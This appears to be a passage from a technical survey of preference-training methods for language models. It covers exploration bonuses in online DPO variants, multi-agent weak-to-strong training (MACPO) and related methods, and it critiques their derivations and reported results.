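Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduce SELM in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Its loss is almost the same as XPO's, and the main difference is the reference model that the bonus pushes away from. XPO's experiments always used the original model as the reference. SELM replaces it after each round with the newly trained model, so the bonus discourages responses that the latest model already tends to give. SELM also reuses an existing preference dataset. A judge ranks the model's new response together with the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, and the best and worst of the three form the new preference pair.

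The researchers trained two models for three rounds on UltraFeedback, using PairRM, a ranking model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, they report gains over the starting models of 16.2 points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Online DPO with the same data accounts for most of these gains. DPO reached 22.2 on Zephyr and 33.2 on Llama, while SELM reached 24.3 and 34.7, so the bonus added 2.1 and 1.5 points. On Llama, DPO had scored 33.9 a round earlier, which reduces SELM's lead over DPO's best result to 0.8. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, SELM led DPO by 0.15 for Zephyr and 0.07 for Llama.

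Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that DPO favours untested responses indiscriminately and that SELM favours the promising ones. Their theorem states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses typical of a certain low-reward policy. This policy minimises the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, subject to a KL penalty for leaving $\pi_\theta$, and works out to be

$$\pi_\theta\,e^{-\hat r_\theta/\beta}=\pi_\theta\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

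The low-reward policy is always the reference model itself, so the theorem only restates that the bonus makes reference responses less likely. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, SELM also gave higher implicit rewards than DPO to both the preferred and the rejected responses, which suggests a broad shift.

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), the method of Cen and colleagues, deals with a gap in the general recipe. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged but raises $V(r)$. A learner could therefore satisfy the optimism term by adding a huge constant, which would not affect the policy. VPO rules this out by requiring rewards to average zero over a fixed "calibration" distribution of responses, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The bonus then becomes

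$$V=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the reference model supplies the calibration responses, VPO's bonus pushes in the same direction as XPO's extra term. A fixed dataset provides no feedback on new responses, so VPO reverses the bonus's sign there and becomes pessimistic about untested responses. If the calibration set consists of the dataset's preferred responses, the reversed bonus is the SFT term that developers add to DPO to limit likelihood displacement.

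VPO's guarantee is weaker than XPO's. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and its bound grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. In a simulation with ten possible responses, averaged over 50 runs, training with a suitable bonus lost slightly more reward than the baseline in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run.

### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object that the standard optimism term has no effect at all under a KL penalty. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the best achievable KL-penalised reward is

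$$V(r)=\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

DPO expresses the reward through the policy as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this gives

$$V=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\beta\log 1=0$$

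The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the policy is, so the bonus is constant and only the DPO loss remains.

The objection does not apply to the losses that XPO, SELM and VPO use. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses from $V$, which leaves

$$0-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

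This does depend on the policy. VPO's calibration has the same effect, while XPO's proof uses a different argument. The SELM and VPO papers both include their adjustments in the derivation, so the objection really concerns the unadjusted recipe. Li, Oh and Li acknowledge that the implemented losses work and treat them as special cases of their own method.

Their criticism of VPO is narrower. VPO's proof requires a fixed calibration set with an average reward of zero. In practice, VPO uses rejected responses as this set, and their average reward need not be zero. Adding a constant to the rewards can fix this for any given set, but the set doesn't stay fixed, because the rejected responses change as the model does.

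The objection is stronger when developers replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. With the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula, the unadjusted bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses. This bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference model, so it discourages exploration. Li, Oh and Li tested the unadjusted bonus with two alternative distance measures on two models. It lowered the win rate by 1 to 4 points in three of the four cases and raised it by 0.6 points in the other.

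### The General Exploratory Bonus

Their replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), starts from a condition for optimism. If two responses have the same probability under the current policy, the bonus should push harder against the one that the reference model gives more often. Under a KL penalty, GEB satisfies this condition by averaging a decreasing function of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the reference model's responses. The researchers tried $-\pi_\theta$, $1/\pi_\theta$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi_\theta)$. The $-\log\pi_\theta$ used in XPO and SELM also qualifies.

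Meeting the condition does not ensure that a bonus favours rare responses, because training starts with the policy equal to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. The table shows how two small changes to the policy affect the average bonus:

| Bonus | C rises from 1% to 2%, at A's expense | C falls from 1% to 0.1%, to A's benefit |
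|---|---|---|
| $-\log\pi_\theta$ (XPO, SELM) | +0.003 | +0.014 |
| $-\pi_\theta$ (GEB) | +0.007 | −0.006 |
| $1/\pi_\theta$ (GEB) | −0.49 | +8.99 |

Only the $-\pi_\theta$ bonus favours making C more common and penalises making it rarer. The XPO bonus rewards any departure from the reference model, including both of these changes, but gives a larger reward for making C rarer. The $1/\pi_\theta$ bonus strongly favours making C rarer.

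Training on samples reduces this problem. C appears in only 1% of the reference model's responses, so a small sample usually contains only A and B. When training lowers their probabilities, C gains part of what they lose. Li, Oh and Li also apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so it does not lower the probability of a rare response that wins its comparison. This restriction raised the win rate by up to 2.6 points, with gains in all nine combinations of bonus and distance measure that they tried. But it also makes the bonus resemble a stronger version of what DPO already does, which is to lower the probability of the rejected response in each pair. Their comparisons do not separate the benefit of exploration from that of this stronger penalty.

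They trained two models on UltraFeedback prompts for three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its starting model under a KL penalty:

| Training | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, $-\pi_\theta$ | 81.0% | 74.3% |
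| GEB, $1/\pi_\theta$ | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi_\theta)$ | 79.7% | 75.0% |

None of the three older bonuses clearly beat DPO on both models. SELM improved on DPO only with Llama, and XPO did so only with Mistral. VPO matched DPO on Mistral and did worse on Llama. These differences are at most 1.5 points, and the researchers did not repeat the runs.

Over five runs of each method, GEB's average lead over DPO was 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama, with a standard deviation of about one point for each method. The GEB scores come from the best of several bonus weights, which gave GEB an advantage because DPO has no such weight to tune. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model scored 25.7 after DPO and 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 after the three versions of GEB. With GEB, the responses became less typical of the reference model but hardly more varied in wording.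 Distinct word pairs made up 27.0% of all word pairs after DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% after GEB.

A more direct test used mathematics problems whose correct answers the model seldom gives. The researchers removed every training problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000, and used a program to check the answers. They then counted the test problems that the trained models could solve within 16 attempts:

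| Test | DPO | GEB, range of the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, and they don't depend on a reward model's scores. They also appear on problems that random sampling rarely solves, where theory predicts the greatest benefit. However, $1/\pi_\theta$ did at least as well as $-\pi_\theta$ on every test, even though the two bonuses give opposite incentives at the start of training. The form of the bonus may therefore matter less than the restriction to rejected responses.

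### Bonuses based on past comparisons

None of the bonuses so far records which kinds of responses judges have already compared. The simplest way to record this is to count. A count-based bonus is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried an option. This factor is about 0.71 after two trials and 0.03 after 900. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies this idea to preference training. Exact counts are of little use for text because almost every long response is new, so the count has to treat similar responses as partly the same.

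Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure similarity with the model's own internal representations. Their method, DEPO, averages a frozen reference model's final-layer activations over the tokens of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The difference between the vectors of two responses, $\psi$, represents the pair. A matrix accumulates the pairs that judges have compared:

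$$V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top,\qquad b(\psi)=\gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

Here $V$ is a matrix, not the value of a policy as before, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. The uncertainty $b$ is large when two responses differ in a way that few past pairs did. If each pair belonged to one of several categories, represented by orthogonal vectors of length 1, then $b$ would equal $\gamma/\sqrt{\lambda+N}$ for a category with $N$ past comparisons. DEPO's uncertainty therefore extends a count-based bonus to pairs that are similar but not identical.

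DEPO adds $b$ to the bonus of an earlier method, POPO. For each past pair of responses, the training objective gains a term $\sigma(z+b)$, where $z$ depends on how far the policy has changed the probability of one of the responses. Ideally, the policy would generate new responses and earn a larger bonus for those with a high $b$. To save computation, DEPO reuses past pairs, for which $b$ is fixed, so $b$ only changes the slope of the sigmoid and thus the size of the gradient for a response the model has already given. With the recommended setting, $b$ is about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the gradient by at most about 2%. The printed objective also raises the probability of a response that the bonus, as defined, would make less likely, though this may be a misprint.

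Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with another 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. In a separate experiment they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write programs, preferring whichever of two programs passed more tests:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Easy programs | Medium programs | Hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
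| Online DPO | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

XPO beat DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same lead as in Xie and colleagues' own experiment, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. DEPO led by 5.4 points. All the gains were much smaller on held-out prompts, where the judge was the same model as in training.

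DEPO's comparisons also spread more evenly over the 512 dimensions of the representation space. On an evenness index with a maximum of 1, DEPO scored 0.81, POPO 0.77 and DPO 0.73. However, if the program follows the printed objective, the uncertainty estimate seems too weak to explain DEPO's lead over POPO. The lead also depends on the bonus weight. DEPO's win rate on held-out prompts was 72.2% with a tenth of the recommended weight and 72.4% with twice that weight, no better than DPO's.

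In XPO, Xie and colleagues pair a response from the current policy with one from the reference model because, in theory, taking both from the current policy can prevent exploration when $\beta$ is small. But Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that DEPO did better with both responses from the current policy. Its win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 92.5%, compared with 91.7% when one response came from the original reference model and the other from the previous round's policy. They suggest that pairs with a response from the original model are too easy to judge, so the policy learns less from them.

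## Weak teachers and a strong student that learn from each other

Exploration bonuses can only promote responses that the model being trained writes. Other models can supply good responses that it would seldom write itself. Multi-Agent Contrastive Preference Optimization (MACPO; Lyu et al., ICLR 2025) builds on this idea. Several small models and one large model learn from each other's good responses, and each learns to avoid bad responses written by a copy of itself.

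The small models are the weak teachers and the large one is the strong student. As in earlier experiments at OpenAI, the small models stand in for people who must supervise a model more capable than themselves. Lyu and colleagues wanted to prevent the student from copying its teachers' mistakes and to avoid the risk that it collapses if it keeps training on its own responses. They propose to reinforce good responses that are unfamiliar to a model because another model wrote them, and to penalize bad responses that are familiar because a copy of the model wrote them.

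### A good and a bad version of every model

The teachers were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the student was Llama-2-70B. All four were base models without instruction training. The researchers ran separate experiments on three sets of human-labelled conversations: HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless, which are two parts of the HH-RLHF dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has labels for whether a response is safe. Each experiment used 10,000 training examples, split into two halves.

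The first half of the data trains the teachers. One version of each teacher learns by SFT to reproduce the good responses, and a negative copy learns to reproduce the bad ones. The researchers keep only the prompts from the second half. One of the good teachers answers them, and the student learns by SFT from its answers. A negative copy of the student learns in the same way from a negative teacher's answers. The student therefore never trains directly on a human-labelled response.

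This gives eight models, four good and four bad. The bad models then stay fixed, while the good ones go through three rounds of preference training.

### One round of training

In each round, the student trains first:

1. Each teacher answers every prompt.
2. The student's probabilities give a perplexity for each answer, and the answer with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred response.
3. The student's negative copy writes the rejected response.
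4. The student trains on these pairs.
5. The updated student answers the prompts, and its answers become the preferred responses for all the teachers.
6. Each teacher trains on these answers, with the rejected responses coming from its own negative copy.

The loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. The SFT term's influence depends on whether the software sums or averages it over the response's tokens. If it sums, as in the printed formula, and $\beta=0.1$, DPO initially gives the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability a weight of 0.05, while the SFT term gives it a weight of 0.2. The student would then mainly imitate its teachers. If the software averages, the SFT weight for a 100-token response is only 0.002, and DPO dominates.

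Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. The teachers give these answers, with invented perplexities:

| Teacher | Answer | Perplexity under the student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "Candle wax is made by bees." | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | "Let it harden, scrape it off and wash the cloth." | 9 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Freeze the cloth, snap off the wax and iron the rest into brown paper." | 12 |

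Mistral's answer becomes the preferred response. The filter removes the useless answer about bees, but also the more unusual of the two good answers. The student's negative copy writes "Throw it away, it's ruined", which becomes the rejected response.

After training on this pair and thousands of others, the student answers the question again: "Scrape off the hard wax, then iron the stain through a paper towel." All three teachers now train on this answer as their preferred response. Each teacher's rejected response comes from its own negative copy. In the second round, the teachers answer the question again, and the student trains on the least surprising of their new answers.

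The student's own ordinary answer never appears in its training pair. The student learns to prefer a teacher's answer to a deliberately bad one, even if its own ordinary answer would have been better than both.

### Four other ways to build pairs

Lyu and colleagues compared MACPO with four methods that build preference pairs without new human judgements. They used DPO to train on each method's pairs, so the experiment largely compares ways of making preference pairs. However, they don't mention an SFT term when describing these baselines, so the losses may also have differed.

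*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A language model answered multiple-choice questions about which of two responses was more harmless. Its choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, were used to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. The MACPO experiments used one of the weak teachers, based on Llama-2-7B, as the judge.

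*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tried to do without an AI judge. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a judge's choice between them can be mostly noise. RLCD instead uses two versions of the prompt, which might differ only in asking for a "harmless" or a "harmful" answer, and always labels the response to the first as preferred. With pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model, human raters favoured RLCD over RLAIF on harmlessness by 5.62 to 3.38, where the two scores add up to 9. With pairs from a 30-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 4.71 to 4.29, perhaps because the larger model was a better judge for RLAIF. The original method trained a preference model and then used reinforcement learning, while Lyu and colleagues applied DPO to pairs from the untrained Llama-2-70B.

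In self-rewarding, a model judges its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first used 1,630 examples of scored responses to teach Llama-2-70B to judge. They then had the model write four responses to each prompt and score each from 0 to 5, and trained it on the best and the worst with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after SFT to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. The version in the MACPO experiments sampled only two responses per prompt, and its description doesn't mention teaching the model to judge.

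The fourth method, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), is the closest to MACPO. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to prefer the responses in an SFT dataset to its own, then repeated this with new responses from the updated model. In the MACPO experiments, responses from the weak teachers replaced the dataset. Like MACPO, SPIN therefore trained the student on unfamiliar preferred responses and familiar rejected ones, but unlike MACPO, it used the student's normal answers as the rejected responses.

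### Reward scores

An existing reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored the answers to the test prompts. The researchers converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a raw score of zero becomes 50:

| Training | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher responses | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 | 49.41 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 40.71 | 58.63 | 55.52 | 51.62 |
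| SPIN, round 2 | 38.81 | 58.28 | 40.97 | 46.02 |
| RLCD | 52.77 | 59.23 | 53.77 | 55.26 |
| RLAIF | 45.26 | 56.37 | 59.21 | 53.61 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 | 56.57 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 | 59.47 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 | 67.35 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 | 67.85 |

After one round, MACPO led the best baseline by 2.9 points on average but was no better than RLCD on HH-Harmless. Most of its advantage appeared in the second round, after the teachers had learned from the student. The third round added only half a point. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the second-round gain, because repeating RLAIF and RLCD for three rounds changed their averages by less than half a point.

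Lyu and colleagues' evidence that the self-alignment methods collapse is uneven. Self-rewarding fell only from 56.57 to 55.62 in its third round, and still improved slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. This drop doesn't contradict the steady gains Yuan and colleagues reported, because they ran only two rounds of DPO. SPIN fell much further, but almost entirely because of PKU-SafeRLHF.

### GPT-4o and human judges

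GPT-4o and human annotators also compared answers to 100 prompts from each dataset. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders. The table averages the results over the three datasets, with ties making up the rest. The "confidence loss" is an earlier weak-to-strong method that mixes the student's own predictions into its training targets.

| MACPO's opponent | GPT-4o: MACPO wins | GPT-4o: MACPO loses | Humans: MACPO wins | Humans: MACPO loses |
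|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 67% | 15% | 68% | 13% |
| Self-rewarding | 64% | 13% | 67% | 15% |
| Confidence loss | 81% | 4% | 83% | 6% |

The two kinds of judge agree closely, so the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of the reward model. Some of the improvement may be due to longer responses. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, the MACPO model wrote about 115 words on beaches, temples and food, while the RLCD model wrote 19. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when rating helpfulness, and the comparisons did not correct for length.

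MACPO's advantage over RLCD almost disappeared on MT-Bench, where the students trained on HH-Helpful scored 4.63 out of 10 with MACPO, 4.59 with RLCD, 4.16 with RLAIF, 3.69 with self-rewarding and 2.56 with SPIN. But on prompts from HH-Helpful, GPT-4o had preferred MACPO to RLCD by 69 wins to 15. MACPO's good and bad models both learned from that dataset, so some of its lead there may come from matching the dataset's style better.

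The MT-Bench scores are also low for a model of this size. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.94 before SPIN and 6.78 after it, although the two papers may have used different versions of GPT-4 to mark the answers. Chen and colleagues started with a model trained on conversations generated with OpenAI's models. MACPO's student learned from small base models after brief SFT, and the method did not turn it into a strong general assistant.

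### What each part contributes

Lyu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The student's scores began to fall in the second round when its own good responses replaced the teachers'. The student also ended up worse when the teachers stayed frozen after SFT.

Replacing the student's own bad responses with those of the negative teachers caused a large drop. This fits the finding that DPO's squeezing effect is worse when rejected responses are improbable from the start. But the researchers didn't report how probable either kind of bad response was under the student model. The student's bad responses come from its negative copy, a separate model that shares its base model, so the good student might still seldom write them.

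In every pair for the student, a small teacher wrote the preferred response and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The student could therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise the teachers' style, without learning what makes an answer good. In RLCD, Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the prompts for the two responses as similar as possible. Taking both responses from teachers should reduce the risk, but in MACPO it made the results worse. At least on these tests, any harm from the difference in style was therefore smaller than the benefit of using the student's own bad responses. Other experiments have linked pairs whose responses come from different models to weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

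With one teacher, the student's scores fell after the second round on all three datasets, while with three teachers they kept rising. The researchers suggest that more teachers protect against collapse by providing more diverse responses. However, they did not measure diversity, and the improvement could also come from the filter having more answers to choose from.

Replacing the filter with a random choice among the three teachers' answers separates these explanations to some extent:

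| Selection of the preferred response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 59.47 | 67.35 | 67.85 |
| Random teacher | 55.35 | 64.63 | 64.50 |

Without the filter, MACPO's first-round score was level with RLCD's, so the filter accounts for its early lead. Its score still rose a lot in the second round. Scores then stayed roughly flat, which suggests that having several models write the responses may help prevent a decline even without the filter.

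### Unfamiliar or simply better

The researchers argue that MACPO works because it reinforces unfamiliar good responses. To support this, they sampled 100 responses to helpfulness questions from the student and each teacher, and measured their perplexity under the student and their reward:

| Author | Perplexity under the student | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B (student) | 9.80 | 37.96 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.87 | 42.94 |
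| Mistral-7B | 11.95 | 42.63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.00 | 42.31 |

The teachers' responses were less expected. A rise in perplexity from 9.80 to 11.87 makes a 50-token response about 14,000 times less probable. But the teachers' responses also scored 4 to 5 points higher. Although the student was the larger model, it started out worse at the task than its weak teachers. Preferring their responses could therefore have helped because the responses were better, regardless of which model wrote them.

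The filter always picks the answer that is least surprising under the student model, which suggests that its benefit comes from the quality of the answers or their familiarity to the student. The choice of teacher alone does not easily explain the benefit. Always picking Llama-3's response would have raised the average reward of the preferred responses by only about 0.3 points over a random choice. The filter may pick better answers for each prompt, which averages over teachers would not show. Familiarity may also contribute, because answers close to what the student already writes may be easier to learn from.

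MACPO's student did worse with frozen teachers, even though they kept supplying responses that another model wrote. The best results came from teachers that kept training on the student's answers, which improved them but probably also made them write more like the student. The version with one teacher also used only preferred responses from another model, and its student still declined after two rounds.

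### Why SPIN got worse

SPIN also reinforces the teachers' responses and penalizes the student's, so its poor results show that this combination isn't enough. Chen and colleagues derive what an ideal round of SPIN does. If $\pi_{\text{target}}$ is the distribution of the preferred responses and the network can represent the solution, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

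The policy stops changing only when it matches the target. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target therefore limits how good the model can become. The limit was high in their experiments because the preferred responses came from a dataset that OpenAI's models had helped to generate, and the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. If the target were weak teachers, a perfectly trained student would become a copy of them.

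The formula also allows the student to overshoot the teacher. Suppose a teacher gives two possible answers 60% and 40% of the time, and the student gives each half of the time. With $\beta=1$, one ideal round makes the student match the teacher. With $\beta=0.1$, it takes the student to 98% and 2%, and the next round swings the student almost completely to the other answer. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so this may not have happened in the MACPO experiments, but Chen and colleagues note that a larger coefficient makes training more stable.

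A more practical problem is that SPIN penalizes the student's answer even when it is better than the teacher's. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested this rule with a much stronger teacher, GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one response and the student wrote five, and GPT-4o scored all six. The full method, Direct Nash Optimization, trains with DPO on pairs in which one response scored clearly higher, whoever wrote it. The researchers compared it with stricter rules over three rounds, using win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2's prompts:

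| Rule for the preferred response | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| Higher-scoring response, from either model | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| Teacher's response, only where it scores higher | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Higher-scoring response, from the student only | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's response, always | 35.2% | 42.0% |

In the first round, the teacher's responses averaged 4.86 out of 6 and the student's averaged 3.28. By the third round, the student's average was 0.26 higher than the teacher's, so a rule that always preferred the teacher would often have rejected the better answer. Always using the teacher's unfamiliar response gave a slightly lower length-corrected score than using only the student's responses.

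These results are only suggestive. Without the length correction, always preferring the teacher did as well as the full method. Each figure comes from a single training run, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the final judge. Tsai and colleagues warn that they have not checked the length correction on responses as long as the full method's, which averaged 5,324 characters.

MACPO avoids SPIN's mistake of rejecting the student's ordinary answers. It takes its rejected responses from a model trained to write bad ones, so they should almost always be worse than the preferred responses, even after the student has become better than its teachers.

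### The gap between good and bad responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on unfamiliarity. It holds that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both come from models weaker than itself. Its theoretical analysis uses logistic regression, in which each model is a list of numbers that points more or less in the correct direction. Suppose the correct direction is $(1,0,0,0)$, and the other three numbers are errors. A student at $(0.8,0.6,0,0)$ learns from the difference between a mediocre teacher and a bad one:

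$$(0.8,0.6,0,0)+0.2\,\big[(0.7,0,0.71,0)-(0.1,0,0,0.99)\big]\approx(0.92,0.6,0.14,-0.20)$$

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct direction, the student rises from 0.80 to 0.82, although the teachers score only 0.70 and 0.10. The difference between the teachers contains more error than useful signal, but their errors point in different directions from the student's. A small step along that difference therefore raises the correct part of the student from 0.80 to 0.92, while its total error rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. In high dimensions, errors are usually close to independent in this way. Too large a step would make the student worse, because the error added from the teachers grows with the size of the step.

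This explanation fits the MACPO results well. The negative copies stay fixed while the teachers improve, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses probably widens after the first round, when the student's scores jump. In SPIN, the gap starts at about 4 to 5 reward points and shrinks as the student catches up with its teachers. RLCD deliberately creates a gap without using another model's responses, and nearly matches MACPO on MT-Bench.

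Lyu and colleagues did not report rewards for the rejected responses, so the size of MACPO's gap is unknown. Widening the gap may also stop helping at some point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that gains level off in real language models, and Tsai and colleagues found that raising the minimum score gap from one point to five had little effect. The length-corrected win rate changed by at most 2.4 points, although the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815.

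A direct test would compare training the student on teacher responses with training it on its own responses, using preferred responses with equal rewards and the same rejected responses. If the teachers' responses still gave better results, unfamiliarity would be a more convincing explanation. The experiment without teacher responses comes closest, but it changed both the source and the quality of the preferred responses.

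### Supervision and safety

MACPO needs more human supervision than is apparent from its student's training pairs. The negative teachers learn from labelled bad responses, which the version with plain SFT does not use. A developer who has such labels could instead train a reward model on them, or train the student on the human pairs with DPO. Lyu and colleagues did not test either alternative, so it is unclear whether exchanging responses makes better use of the labels.

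The method also differs from the situation it is meant to imitate, because developers can't retrain human supervisors on the student's answers as they can a small model. If people are the weak teachers, MACPO could at best train models that imitate them, and those models stop being independent of the student once they learn from it. An error that the student passes to all three teachers could come back to it as a preferred response in the next round, and no step checks the answers against new human judgements.

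*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that when the people or models comparing responses were unreliable, DPO did worse than iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to improve the SFT data. Iterative label refinement replaces a training example when the model's own alternative wins the comparison, then retrains the model from scratch. MACPO avoids unreliable comparisons by deciding in advance which response is preferred. Both methods improve the responses that the model learns from, but their DPO baselines were subject to different kinds of error, so the results don't show which method is better.

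The safety evidence comes only from ordinary test prompts. Lyu and colleagues did not try to jailbreak the trained models, so a high reward on HH-Harmless doesn't show that they would resist a determined attacker. In one example, a user asks for the cruelest thing to say to someone. The plain SFT model replies "You are worthless", while the MACPO model explains the damage such language can do. The method also requires developers to train a deliberately harmful copy of their strongest model, and they would have to keep that copy secure.

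All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the student had no instruction training before the experiment. A current model would probably start with much better responses than its small teachers, so training it to prefer their answers might help less. The paper reports no repeated runs, and outside researchers do not appear to have replicated the results.

### Later methods with similar ideas

*TeachBack* (2026) also trains teacher and student on each other's responses, but one model plays both roles. As the teacher, the model sees a problem along with privileged information, and as the student it sees only the problem. The method measures how much training has changed the probability of a response in each setting $c$:

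$$A^c_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}{|y|}$$

A DPO-style loss trains the student to prefer the teacher's response by giving it a higher $A$ than the student's own. The teacher learns to prefer the student's response, even though that response may be no more accurate. This presumably encourages the teacher to write explanations closer to what the student could produce. If so, *TeachBack* makes good responses more familiar to the student, the opposite of MACPO's stated aim.

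*DUET* (2026), a method for making models obey prohibitions, also uses a good and a bad teacher but needs no stored preference pairs. The student writes a response, and both teachers give their probabilities for each next token. Where these probabilities differ greatly, training moves the student's probabilities towards the good teacher's and away from the bad teacher's. The two teachers have the same weights, so developers don't need to train a separate harmful model. The student also learns from its own responses, which removes the difference in authorship between MACPO's preferred and rejected responses.

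## Other ways for a weak teacher to train a strong student

MACPO's weak teachers give their student whole responses, which are supposed to help the student because they are unfamiliar to it. In other methods, the teacher provides only a label, a confidence score or a change in probability. Some of these methods work by strengthening what the student already predicts.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

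The idea of using small models in place of human supervisors comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could outperform the weaker model. The experiment had three steps:

1. A small pretrained model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, and a strong pretrained model learns from these labels, including the wrong ones.
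3. Another copy of the strong model learns from correct labels. Its score serves as the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that perfectly imitates its teacher has a PGR of zero, and ordinary training should produce such a student given unlimited data. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher PGR because a pretrained model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do.

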